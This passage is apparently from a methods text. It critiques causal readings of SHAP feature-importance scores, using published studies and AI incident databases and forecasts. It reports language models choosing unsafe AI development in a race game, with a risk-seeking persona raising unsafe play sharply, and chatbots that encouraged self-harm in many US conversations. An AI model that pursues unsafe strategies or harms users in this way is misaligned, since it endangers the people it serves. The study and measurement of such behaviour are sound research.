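Sensitivity analysis doesn't remove unmeasured confounding. It calculates how much of it there would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose an analyst has no data on AI use and finds that incidents rise by 0.9 for each standard deviation of AI staff. Let U be a hidden confounder, also with a standard deviation of 1, that has a correlation of ρ with staff numbers and raises incidents by γ per standard deviation. If the true effect of staff is θ, the analyst will find a slope of

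θ + γ·ρ

For the true effect to be zero, γ·ρ must equal 0.9. A confounder with a correlation of 0.7 would need an effect of about 1.29. With a correlation below 0.64, no confounder could account for the whole slope, because it would have to cause more variation in incidents than there is. AI use in the use-first story meets these demanding requirements exactly, with a correlation of 0.9 and an effect of 1, though they might seem implausible without subject knowledge. A slope of 0.1 would be far more fragile, since a correlation of 0.3 and an effect of 0.33 could explain it away.

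The strength of the measured confounders is one guide to what is plausible. To measure it for a yes-or-no treatment, Brockschmidt and colleagues take the raw difference in outcomes between treated and untreated cases and subtract the difference that remains after adjusting for all the measured variables. They then divide this gap among the variables using Shapley's rule. Finding the features that make a treatment work better or worse is a separate task, and a confounder that shifts the outcomes of treated and untreated cases equally has no importance for it, however much it biases the comparison.

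In simulations with 17 variables, including five confounders, the method consistently ranked the confounders highest. In data from an HIV drug trial, the scores were close to zero, as they should be when doctors assign treatment at random. In a study of heart catheters in intensive care, the method identified a measure of illness severity, which affects both who gets a catheter and who dies, as important and gave a patient ID number a score near zero.

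The method assumes that adjusting for all the measured variables is enough to remove confounding, so it cannot reveal a hidden confounder, and the measured variables may be a poor guide to how strong a hidden one is. At Facebook, substantial bias remained even with the 5,000 features. The method also requires every variable to precede the treatment. In the staffing example, the raw slope for staff is 0.9 and the adjusted slope is 0, so the same subtraction would attribute the whole 0.9 to confounding by AI use. If hiring comes before AI use, that 0.9 is the effect of the policy.

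## How published studies read importance scores

Few researchers who publish a ranking of features have an experiment to check it against, so readers depend on how the researchers describe it. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, studied those descriptions in business research. They searched for papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME, a related method that fits a simple regression to a model's predictions around one case and reports the coefficients. They went through the more than 700 matches until they had 150 papers that actually used at least one of the methods. SHAP appeared in 91% of these and LIME in 14%.

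### The wording of 150 business papers

For each paper, they looked for evidence that the authors understood the scores as explanations of a model's predictions. If they found none, they recorded the sentences that suggested a different reading. They then sorted the papers into three groups.

| Group | What the paper does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Clearly uses the scores to draw conclusions about the outcome itself | 42% (63 papers) |
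| Ambiguous | Uses wording that a reader could take that way | 15% |
| Proper | Uses the scores only to explain the model | 43% |

About 76% of the controversial papers appeared in top journals, but so did 109 (73%) of all 150 papers. About 44% of papers in top journals were controversial, compared with 37% elsewhere, so top journals did not filter these papers out.

Most conclusions were about the direction of a feature's effect, the relative importance of the features, or a short list of the most important ones. In one typical sentence, a positive SHAP value means a variable "has a facilitative effect" on the outcome. Another offers feature rankings to policymakers as "evidence for strategies". A paper on hotels claimed to identify what drives guest satisfaction and advised managers to plan services accordingly. Some authors recommended SHAP as a replacement for ordinary regression.

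Ragodos and colleagues' 42% is the share of papers that make claims about how features relate to the outcome in the data, and such claims can be purely descriptive. One of their typical sentences ranks features by their importance "in predicting" the outcome, which is accurate as it stands. The share that makes causal claims is therefore probably lower, although the advice to hotel managers depends on a causal claim.

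### How often the conclusions are wrong

Ragodos and colleagues also tested these readings on simulated data. They generated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and used a linear rule to decide which to approve. A neural network trained on these data classified 86% of new applicants correctly. For one married applicant with no late payments, SHAP gave his payment record the largest positive score and his marriage the largest negative one, although the rule gives credit score the most weight and slightly favors married applicants.

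Of these scores, only the one for marriage is an error by SHAP's own standard, because it has the wrong sign. John is married and marriage helps, so an accurate model would have given it a small positive score. The average simulated applicant has 12 late payments, so John's clean record is a good explanation of why his prediction is above average. But it would be a mistake to conclude that late payments matter most in general.

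They then repeated the test on 100 simulated data sets with 3 to 100 features. The conditions were close to ideal, with independent features, a linear rule and no noise. With more than about 20 features, a feature's SHAP value had the same sign as its true effect less than half the time on average, which they describe as worse than random guessing.

Even a perfectly calculated SHAP value would match the sign of a linear model's coefficient in only about half of cases. The value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, so it has the opposite sign to the coefficient whenever the feature is below average. Yet some of the reviewed papers read the sign of a single value as the direction of an effect. Averaging the signed values doesn't help, because for a linear model they average to about zero. One typical recommendation is to choose the options with a positive mean SHAP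 value, but that sign could easily be due to chance.

Ragodos and colleagues derive the same formula and suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average, which recovers the coefficient. On the loan data, this raised the average correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true ranking from near 0 to about 0.6. The remaining errors are more worrying because they come from the model and the data. When marriage made a cosigner more likely, SHAP almost never gave marriage the right sign, even after the correction. A network that scored almost perfectly on new applicants still produced wrong signs, and averaging the SHAP values of ten networks did not significantly improve the results.

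They also tried the correction on real mortgage applications, treating the coefficients of a published regression as the truth. The correction improved the signs for 10 of the 12 features. But that regression is also observational, so the comparison shows only that corrected SHAP values can come closer to coefficients an analyst could have taken directly from the regression.

One review of published studies concludes that researchers should use importance scores to propose hypotheses and then test them by other means. One paper in the review used SHAP to find features that predict whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects of those features with causal forests.

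### Simulations with known causes

Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, ran a similar test for epidemiology. They simulated 100,000 people from birth to age 16, using parameters from a Danish cohort. Each person had yearly counts of three kinds of adverse childhood experience, labelled Loss, SES and Dynamic. They then used each of twelve known rules to determine who developed a disease, and trained six kinds of model on the data from each rule.

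SHAP worked well for a simple rule in which the disease depended on a weighted sum of Loss events, with early years counting most. The plots showed that Loss was the important variable and that its influence declined with age, so an epidemiologist could have guessed the rule from them.

SHAP worked less well when the order of events mattered. Under one rule, a person fell ill if a Dynamic event came before the first Loss event, unless an SES event also occurred. InceptionTime, a neural network, predicted this almost perfectly, with an average precision of 99.98% on unaltered test data. Yet for a person who fell ill, every Dynamic event had a negative SHAP value, as if these events were protective. With XGBoost, some of the values were positive and others negative. The SHAP values didn't show the feature's true role for any of the six models.

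This failure is not surprising, because "before" is a relationship between two events and SHAP has to split it into a separate number for each event in each year, much as it did with the product x1·x2. The evidence is a set of plots for example people, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. It does show that a model's explanation can be untrustworthy even when the model is very accurate.

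A benchmark from finance is more favourable to the scores. The experiments in *Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025) used simulated data on share returns, loan defaults and fraud. Each data set had two true causes and two or three other features that were correlated with the outcome. The test was how many of the two top-ranked features were true causes. For XGBoost models, the average across the three data sets was:

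| Score | Share of top features that were causes |
|---|---|
| XGBoost's built-in importance (gain) | 1.00 |
| SHAP | 0.98 |
| Three gradient-based methods | about 0.47 |

Picking two features at random would score between 0.4 and 0.5, so the gradient-based methods did no better than chance. This is expected because these methods measure the slope of the prediction, and a tree's predictions change only in steps.

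The success of SHAP and gain depends on the design. Every true cause had its own column, so proxies could add little to the model's predictions. In policy data, the cause is often missing, as AI use was in the hiring-freeze example. Even with this design, features that were consequences of fraud received substantial weight. Flaxman and colleagues found a similar problem in real data from a randomised marketing campaign, where the usual SHAP workflow highlighted a column that leaked the outcome.

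In their simulations of eleven families of random causal systems, purely predictive estimates, based only on each feature's correlation with the outcome, had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.68 with the true effects in ten families and 0.86 in the other. Such estimates are useful for finding hypotheses, but the top-ranked feature could easily not be the one with the largest effect.

### Broadband: from a ranking to a programme

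*Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*, an August 2026 paper by Xiao Han, includes a careful caveat but still gives causal advice. The United States has allocated about $65 billion to expanding broadband. Han trained a gradient boosting model on 83,359 census tracts to predict how far each tract's subscription rate falls below the national median. The model used 65 features and explained 53% of the variance in regions held out of training.

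The product of income and education had the highest SHAP score (0.0230), followed by the logarithm of median household income (0.0182) and the share of adults without a high school diploma (0.0110). Median household income itself came 14th, with 0.0026. A tree can make the same splits on a number as on its logarithm, so the two income columns contain the same information, yet the logarithm scored seven times as high. When Han removed the 14 features that combined other features, accuracy did not change and the logarithm of income ranked first, with 0.030.

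Han notes as a limitation that SHAP values reflect associations, "not causal relationships", and adds that there is no unique way to divide credit among correlated features. The paper then makes two kinds of recommendation.

The first is about where to look, an umbrella decision that needs only a prediction and does not use the importance scores. The 10% of tracts with the largest predicted gaps contained 38.0% of the national adoption gap, compared with 35.2% for the 10% with the lowest incomes. Even the prediction adds little, because the survey already measures every tract's subscription rate, and choosing the worst tracts directly would capture 49.8% of the gap. Han anticipates this objection and answers that the framework's main value is the SHAP breakdown, which shows the features most strongly associated with each tract's predicted gap.

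The other recommendation, about what to do, is based on that breakdown. Han grouped the tracts by their SHAP values. In one group of 21,116 mostly urban tracts, income and education contributed most to the predicted gap. Han named it "Affordability-Limited Severe" and suggested that subsidies, income-adjusted prices and digital skills training may warrant investigation. Han named another group "Rural-Elderly". Its 12,826 tracts were almost all rural and had many older residents, and Han described the main federal programme's infrastructure focus as "well-suited to these areas".

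Calling the first group "affordability-limited" gives a reason why people don't subscribe, but the model has no data on broadband prices. "Low-income" would describe the data without giving a reason. If the obstacle is that many residents lack digital skills, subsidies will do little. The choice between subsidies and training depends on whether income or education explains who subscribes, which Han says SHAP cannot settle.

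The rural recommendation has the same weakness. Han notes that the model has no data on infrastructure and that rurality stands in for competition, terrain and building costs, which the analysis cannot separate. The groups are also uncertain, because another clustering method produced substantially different ones.

Han repeatedly calls the groups exploratory and asks for pilot programmes before anyone acts on them. One proposed follow-up study would properly test the affordability explanation by comparing areas just above and below the eligibility threshold for a subsidy. Until someone runs it, an official who sees only a map labelled "Affordability-Limited" will reasonably assume that someone has established the cause.

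### Food crises: a ranking checked against causal estimates

In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) trained models on monthly data from 80 countries to forecast whether a district would be in a food crisis three months ahead. They ranked the features by SHAP and then estimated the causal effects of the same features, a step most policy studies leave for later.

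For the causal estimates, they asked how much an adverse shock of one standard deviation raises the probability of a crisis, compared with the same district's usual conditions. Their method combines a model of the outcome with a model of which districts experience the shock. It is called doubly robust because the estimate is still valid if only one of the two models is right, provided the data include the confounders.

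| Feature | Place in the SHAP ranking | Effect on crisis probability |
|---|---|---|
| Local food price level | First overall | None detectable |
| INFORM Risk Index, a composite country risk score | Second overall | Could not be estimated |
| Number of displaced people | First among conflict features | Could not be estimated |
| Conflict events in the ACLED database | Among the lowest | +1.7 points (0.8 to 2.6) |
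| Conflict events in the UCDP database | Among the lowest | +4.9 points (3.1 to 6.8) |

A government that followed the ranking would try to lower the general level of food prices. The causal estimates instead suggest targeting sudden local price spikes, which raise the probability of a crisis by 1.0 point (0.1 to 1.8), and outbreaks of violence. Only the climate and agriculture features looked important on both measures.

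High prices persist, so they are a good sign of which places are prone to crisis, even if a further rise changes little. Violence is sudden and often local, so it can matter a great deal in a few places and still have a low mean absolute SHAP value, which averages over all cases. The score for the number of displaced people probably also includes some of the effect of earlier fighting.

The causal estimates are also observational, so this comparison doesn't settle the ranking. An effect listed as "none detectable" may not be zero, and one listed as "could not be estimated" could be any size. The risk index barely changes within a district, and the displacement figures exist only for whole countries, so the effects of neither could be separated from those of a district's permanent characteristics. When Machefer and colleagues call conflict events the "primary causal drivers", they are comparing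 them only with features whose effects they could measure. Estimates from the two conflict databases also differ by a factor of almost three.

Some of the wording is still loose. The caption to the SHAP plots says they show "marginal effects" on the probability of a food crisis, but SHAP describes the model's output. The title refers to "actionable drivers", but a food agency cannot stop a war. It can send food when fighting breaks out, and for that it needs to know that conflict events raise the risk of a crisis within three months.

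### An AI race study that corrected its own reading

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a game about competition between AI companies. In each round, a company chooses between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize, but its risk of losing everything rises with how often it chose unsafe development. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%.

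To find out what the players responded to, the researchers trained a random forest for each model to predict unsafe choices from five features: the player's last move, the opponent's last move, the gap in progress, the risk level and the round. They then computed each feature's share of the total SHAP values. For human players, the opponent's last move accounted for 48%, which fits a separate regression in which people tended to copy their opponents.

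For Claude Opus 5, the opponent's last move received 43% of the importance. The researchers write that this figure "reads as strong reciprocity and is not". Opus 5 played unsafe on essentially every decision at low risk and essentially none at high risk. Its opponent was another copy of Opus 5 that behaved the same way, so the opponent's last move revealed the risk level. The forest therefore split the importance between two columns that carried the same information. It also predicted the choices perfectly, so checking its accuracy would not have exposed the problem.

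Pham and colleagues conclude that a feature's share can be interpreted only if the feature varies independently of the others. This also casts some doubt on Claude Sonnet 5's 51% share for the opponent's last move, which they describe as matching the human pattern, because that model too played against a copy of itself. They claim only that the same features organise predictive information differently in each group of players, and they reject the broader claim that language models "use different features".

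The researchers use "drivers" in the heading of their section on these results, but they write in the text that the results are associations, not causal effects. A direct test would take little extra work for language models, because elsewhere in the study the researchers saved the state of a game and asked a model for a new decision under different wording. Changing only the opponent's last move in a saved state would show whether that move affects the model's decision.

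In an experiment in the same study, telling a model that it had the most risk-seeking of six personas, instead of the most cautious, raised its rate of unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The ranking could not have shown this effect because none of the forests had a column for the persona.

### Advice for public administration

In *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning*, published in January 2026, Zhanyu Liu and Yang Yu recommend SHAP and permutation importance over the scores built into tree models, which they say overrate continuous features. They also advise testing models on held-out data and choosing features by theory instead of by what data are available. Changing the measure protects against the bias in impurity importance, and held-out testing protects against ranking the features of a useless model. Choosing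 features by theory should also keep out some consequences of the outcome.

Liu and Yu's guidance on correlated features is incomplete. They warn that partial dependence plots, which show how predictions change with a feature, require independent features, and they recommend accumulated local effects instead. They give no such warning about SHAP or permutation importance, though correlation distorts the rankings from both. They also tell researchers to compare several models and interpret the best one. They suggest resampling to compare the models' accuracy, but not to check whether the rankings agree, so a reader would not learn that a model with nearly equal accuracy might rank a different feature first.

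Liu and Yu say clearly that accurate prediction does not prove a causal relationship and that researchers should confirm their findings with established causal methods. But they also suggest that interpretable machine learning could become "a new paradigm for causal inference", in part by helping researchers choose among competing explanations. For example, studies of how policies spread between governments have proposed dozens of influencing factors, and Liu and Yu suggest putting such factors into one model and using importance scores to select the most important.

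They justify this by calling predictability a necessary condition for causation. But a real cause can score zero when the model also contains the variable through which it acts, as hiring can in the staffing example. An analyst who followed the guide would drop such a cause before testing it with any causal method.

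## Rankings and forecasts built on AI incident records

The broadband and food-crisis studies had outcome measurements for every place they covered, which nobody working on AI incidents has. An incident is recorded only if someone notices a harm, connects it to an AI system and makes it public, and an editor or a program then adds it to a database. An analyst who ranks the predictors of recorded incidents is therefore partly ranking what predicts whether an incident gets recorded.

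### Two databases and their totals

Researchers mostly use two sources, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both depend mainly on news articles but collect them differently.

Contributors submit articles to the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and human editors decide whether each one describes a harm or near harm involving AI. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting records as higher in quality, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media and highly visible cases.

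The OECD monitor is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant events. The models then classify each article the same way, and the event takes the most common label. Of about 1,000 AI-related events a day, around 10 turn out to be incidents or hazards.

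When Mengesha and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor in 2026, the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for all of 2025 and 435 in the OECD monitor for January 2026 alone.

Part of the gap exists because the monitor covers news in many languages, and part comes from how each database counts. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A death, the lawsuit that follows and a feature article about both could therefore count as three incidents. The monitor also includes general stories about a type of harm.

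Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in the United States where a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matches for 2025. After they removed the general stories and the duplicates, three individual cases remained.

One entry in the AI Incident Database can represent thousands of harms. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. An editor could treat the scandal as a single incident or as one per family, and it is hard to say when it began or ended. If it is recorded as a single incident, a model trained to predict the number of entries gives it the same weight as one offensive machine translation.

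### What a count is made of

A count of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Exposure is how much people use the systems. If the count doubles, any of the three may have doubled, and the count alone can't show which.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise AI as the cause, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The share of harms recorded is the product of the six pass rates, so if each filter lets through 80% of cases, only 26% of harms end up in the database. If one filter then improves from 80% to 100%, the count rises by a quarter without any change in harm.

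Here is an invented example of how press attention can affect an importance ranking. Take 200 sectors with equal AI use. Half test their systems well and suffer 90 harms a year each, and the other half test badly and suffer 110. Press attention is unrelated to testing. Half of the sectors get ordinary attention, and 10% of their harms enter the database. Attention to the other half has doubled, and 20% of their harms enter it. Chatbots cause no extra harm, but they interest journalists, so 80% of the high-attention sectors use them, compared with 20% of the others.

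| Sectors compared | Actual harms per sector | Recorded incidents per sector |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, no chatbots | 100, 100 | 18, 12 |
| Poor testing, good testing | 110, 90 | 16.5, 13.5 |
| Doubled attention, ordinary attention | 100, 100 | 20, 10 |

Suppose the analyst has columns for chatbots and testing but none for press attention. With unlimited data, the mean absolute SHAP values are 3.0 for chatbots and 1.5 for testing. The report will call chatbots the top driver of AI incidents, although banning them would prevent no harm and better testing would prevent 20 harms a year in every badly run sector. Checking the model against new records wouldn't expose the mistake, because those records come through the same newspapers.

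If the analyst adds a column for press attention, the chatbot score falls to zero, the testing score stays at 1.5, and press attention ranks first with 5.0. That ranking is correct for recorded incidents. A minister who acted on it would discourage journalists from covering AI, which would reduce the number of incidents recorded but not necessarily the number that occur.

Editors can have the same effect as journalists. Of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, 15 concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 about political manipulation. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of AI-generated media around an election prompted editors to search the Kosovan press, working backwards in time. The search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often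 harm occurs. In a model trained on these entries with country as a feature, Kosovo would still be a strong predictor of political deepfakes.

Counts can fall for similar reasons. An analysis of news coverage by the AI Incident Database attributes its low intake of reports in 2022 to a limitation in data collection rather than fewer incidents.

### Checking the record against mandatory reports

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the self-driving cases in the AI Incident Database against these reports, month by month from January 2019 to February 2025.

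The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the state had up to 22. The correlation between the two series was 0.123. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised it to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months of each series into phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

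Some disagreement was inevitable, because the state's file includes minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The same gap would make a ranking based on the database misleading, since it would mostly show what makes a self-driving crash newsworthy.

The mileage reports help separate risk from the amount of driving. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat while the number per million autonomous miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to growing deployment rather than growing danger. The fall is uncertain (p = 0.27), so the data are also consistent with a constant rate.

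### Ranking the causes of crash severity

Mandatory reports reduce the influence of the press, but they cover only crashes. If an analyst trains a model on them to predict which crashes cause serious injury and ranks the features by SHAP, the ranking applies only to reported crashes. It can differ greatly from a ranking of what causes serious crashes, as these invented figures show.

| Crashes per 10 million miles | Minor | Serious | Share serious |
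|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| With a new braking system | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| At night | 180 | 20 | 10% |

The braking system prevents half of all crashes and causes none. The crashes it prevents are all minor, so a larger share of the remaining ones are serious, and the model predicts higher severity for cars that have the system. A regulator could mistake the system for a danger. Night driving doubles the number of serious crashes, but its importance score is zero because it doubles the number of minor ones too.

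Differences in reporting also distort the records. Suppose robotaxis and human drivers each have 1,000 crashes, 100 of them serious. The robotaxi company reports all of its crashes, while the human drivers report every serious crash but only a third of the 900 minor ones. In the records, 10% of robotaxi crashes are serious, compared with 100 out of 400, or 25%, for human drivers. Robotaxi crashes look much less severe, although the true share of serious crashes is 10% for both. Being reported is a collider here, like hospital admission in the earlier two-disease example.

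An analyst with data on miles driven can avoid the first problem by modelling serious crashes per mile instead of the share of crashes that are serious. Avoiding the second requires a uniform reporting rule or an outcome that is hard to leave unreported, such as deaths.

### A forecast that ranks risk domains

In November 2025, a team at an AI forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database to forecast recorded incidents up to 2030, and revised the work in January 2026. The team did not compute feature importance scores, but it moved from ranking to recommendation in the same way, ranking seven risk domains by projected growth and ending with policy priorities.

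One model forecasts the yearly total. It is a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, and its core is roughly

log(expected incidents in year t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − 2021)

The last term lets growth change after 2021, when the counts started rising faster. Because the formula predicts the logarithm, a constant slope means constant percentage growth. The median forecast grows by 43% to 45% every year, from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030.

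A second model, a multinomial logistic regression, forecasts each domain's share of the total. It gives extra weight to recent years and to domains whose share has recently risen sharply. The team blended these forecasts with historical averages and with equal shares for all domains, and used simulations to produce a 90% interval of about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents in 2030.

The team's main forecast is that incidents could rise 6 to 11 times by 2030. Those multiples use a base of 215, which the paper describes as the 2025 figure, but its table gives 215 as the count for 2024 and 302 as the median for 2025. From a base of 302, the rise would be about 4 to 8 times.

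The forecast also cannot show a decline, because the method smooths the totals so that they never fall and applies the same rule to the domains. The team says it wanted to prevent implausible dips, and it lists endless growth among its assumptions. The projected rise in every domain is therefore partly built into the method. The start date of the growth is also doubtful, because the slope changes in 2021, just after the database launched. The low intake in 2022 makes the growth since then look steeper.

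The 90% interval is the weakest part. The team tested one-year-ahead forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2024, and adjusted the width of the intervals until all three results fell inside, so their falling inside is no evidence that the intervals are right. Even without tuning, intervals that contain the result only half the time would contain all three one time in eight.

The interval for 2030 also looks too narrow. The tuned one-year intervals had an average relative width of 1.68, which presumably means 1.68 times the forecast. The 2030 interval is only 0.66 times as wide as its median, so the five-year forecast would be more certain than the one-year forecasts. The interval corresponds to incidents growing by between 33% and 53% a year for five years.

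The point forecasts did better. Their average error was 10.6%, compared with 14.3% for a simple baseline that extends the recent average. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, but the model was much closer in 2024, which gave it the lower average error. All three of the model's forecasts were too low.

The team's forecast for 2025 also seems to have been too low. Its median was 302 incidents, but Voice&Data reported an early count of 346, and Stanford HAI later gave 362. Editors added at least 37 more entries with 2025 dates between May and July 2026, which would bring the total to about 400. These counts do not show that harm grew faster than the team expected, because Stanford HAI and the team count slightly differently (233 and 215 incidents for 2024, respectively), and six of the new 2025 entries come from a search of the Kosovan press. Editors can add incidents to past years at any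 time, so a forecast of recorded incidents can be scored fairly only if it specifies the date of the count.

### Which domain grows fastest?

The team reports the fastest growth in malicious misuse, misinformation and system safety failures. Its table of medians supports that order only in part.

| Risk domain | Recorded 2024 | Forecast 2025 | Forecast 2030 | Growth from 2025 | Growth from 2024 |
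|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 83 | 76 | 691 | 9.1× | 8.3× |
| Misinformation | 40 | 64 | 419 | 6.5× | 10.5× |
| AI system safety and failures | 40 | 42 | 206 | 4.9× | 5.2× |
| Human–computer interaction | 10 | 30 | 190 | 6.3× | 19× |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 26 | 37 | 181 | 4.9× | 7.0× |
| Privacy and security | 12 | 30 | 123 | 4.1× | 10.3× |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 4 | 20 | 82 | 4.1× | 20.5× |

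The three named domains are the largest in the 2030 forecast. If "fastest growth" means the multiple since 2025, human–computer interaction replaces system safety in the top three. Measured from 2024, the last year with actual counts, system safety grows the slowest of all the domains and socioeconomic harm the fastest. System safety's share of incidents falls from 19% in 2024 to 11% in the 2030 forecast. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the same database, likewise reports that incidents due to lack of capability or robustness, which make up the vast majority of system safety incidents, have fallen as a share of incidents every year since 2021.

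The jump in socioeconomic harm from 4 incidents to 20 in one year is probably an artefact of blending in equal shares for seven domains, which raises the smallest ones. The MIT AI Risk Repository counts at most three such incidents in any year, and the team's slightly different labels show five in 2023. The repository's labels come from a language model reading voluntary reports, and its *Harm Taxonomy* advises readers to treat the resulting trends as indicative.

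The team acknowledges many of these limits. It says that its forecasts cover recorded incidents, not all harm, that one person compiled half of the reports, and that the database alone cannot support credible causal estimates of what policies do. It also says that it does not aim to prescribe specific interventions, but it then recommends that policy target the three domains and that governments prioritise measures such as safety evaluations before deployment, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and staged release in the fastest-growing ones.

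A good forecast of incident counts could help a regulator decide how many people it needs to process reports, because that decision requires only a prediction. The forecast does not show whether staged release would reduce misuse, which is a causal question. The team expects new European rules to raise recorded incidents at first, through better detection and reporting, so a domain could move up the priority ranking because a reporting law was working.

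### The OECD-based projection

An earlier projection used the other database, the OECD monitor. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, January 2025) took the monitor's monthly totals from January 2018 to October 2024 and extended them to 2030 by exponential smoothing, which gives recent months the most weight. In the worst scenario, incidents and hazards could exceed 2,500 a month by 2030. In the average scenario they reach about 1,000 a month, and in the best they decline after 2025.

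Both forecasts include the figure 2,500, but it is a monthly total in one and a yearly total in the other. Even the average case, 12,000 a year, is about six times the hackathon team's median. Most of the difference was already in the starting data, because the monitor counts several times as many events and these totals include hazards.

The projection's starting point has also changed. In Cebrian and colleagues' data, the OECD monitor peaked at 844 incidents and hazards in early 2024. The OECD replaced its method in November 2024, the month after those data end, and began to reclassify older cases. In Stanford HAI's chart, which counts only incidents, the peak is 435 in January 2026. The two peaks differ in scope and method, so comparing them can't establish whether the projection is on course.

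The scenario curves come from exponential smoothing, which uses only past counts, so they contain no estimate of what regulation does. Cebrian and colleagues attribute the gap between the scenarios to regulation by labelling the worst case as unchecked adoption and the best as strong oversight.

They also rank categories by growth and expect the sharpest rise in "robustness and digital security", while the hackathon team put misuse first. The two schemes classify incidents differently, and a cyberattack could count as misuse in one and as a security failure in the other, so the top category depends partly on how the categories are defined.

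Most of the paper is about what happens after the reports arrive. In its simulation, a regulator with limited staff chooses which reports to handle first, and those choices affect what people report later. Prioritizing the highest-risk reports, many of which come from experts, dealt best with severe risks but could neglect problems that ordinary users reported and discourage those users from reporting more. The simulation assumes this feedback rather than demonstrating it. If it is real, a government that acts on a ranking of incident reports will receive new data that seem to confirm the ranking.

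### Correcting for exposure and delay

Two 2026 frameworks borrow from public health, where officials have long had to act on incomplete case counts. Abraham and colleagues correct for delay, then divide by exposure, then adjust for media attention.

The delay correction estimates how many recent incidents are still missing from the database. Suppose 60% of incidents normally have a report within a month, and the database holds 12 from the month that ended 30 days ago. The estimated total for that month is 12 / 0.6 = 20, so 8 are still missing. The size of the correction depends heavily on the type of incident. The average delay was 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

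The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* now charts the time between each incident and its first report, but not the time editors take to add the case. A wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, for example, was added only in 2026. The correction for delays also assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, so it can't account for a special search like the one in Kosovo.

Exposure is harder to measure. Nobody reports how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars given to eight popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, with each star losing half its weight after 24 months. Stars measure developers' interest in a tool, which may be only loosely related to how many people use it to commit fraud. Abraham and colleagues also adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake". Searches may rise because harm has risen, in which case the adjustment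 removes some of the real increase, as adjusting for a mediator would.

With these corrections, the number of deepfake incidents shifted to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. This finding held when Abraham and colleagues varied the settings, but labelling the later period required judgement. Their six-phase rules classified it as "endemic and mitigated". They chose "endemic and unmitigated" instead, because no outside intervention had been shown to reduce the risk structurally. A minister would react very differently to the two labels. The researchers argue that panels of experts should make such decisions, with the statistics as one input.

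### Allowing "unclassifiable" as an answer

In Mengesha and colleagues' method, the analyst first writes a precise question in the form "Among [subjects] that [are exposed in some way], how many [harms] per [period]?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares the trends.

| Classification | Harm per use | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat |
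| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat |

They apply this to US conversations in which users seek support about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024, and that in about 2.4 million of them the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025, they estimate about 12 million conversations, about 4 million of them with such harmful responses. The number of conversations with harmful responses therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. They classify this pattern as "mitigating".

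Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that these entries represent 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 estimate is so much higher almost entirely because two of that year's entries describe large groups of users. An analyst with only the database would have seen a very large increase.

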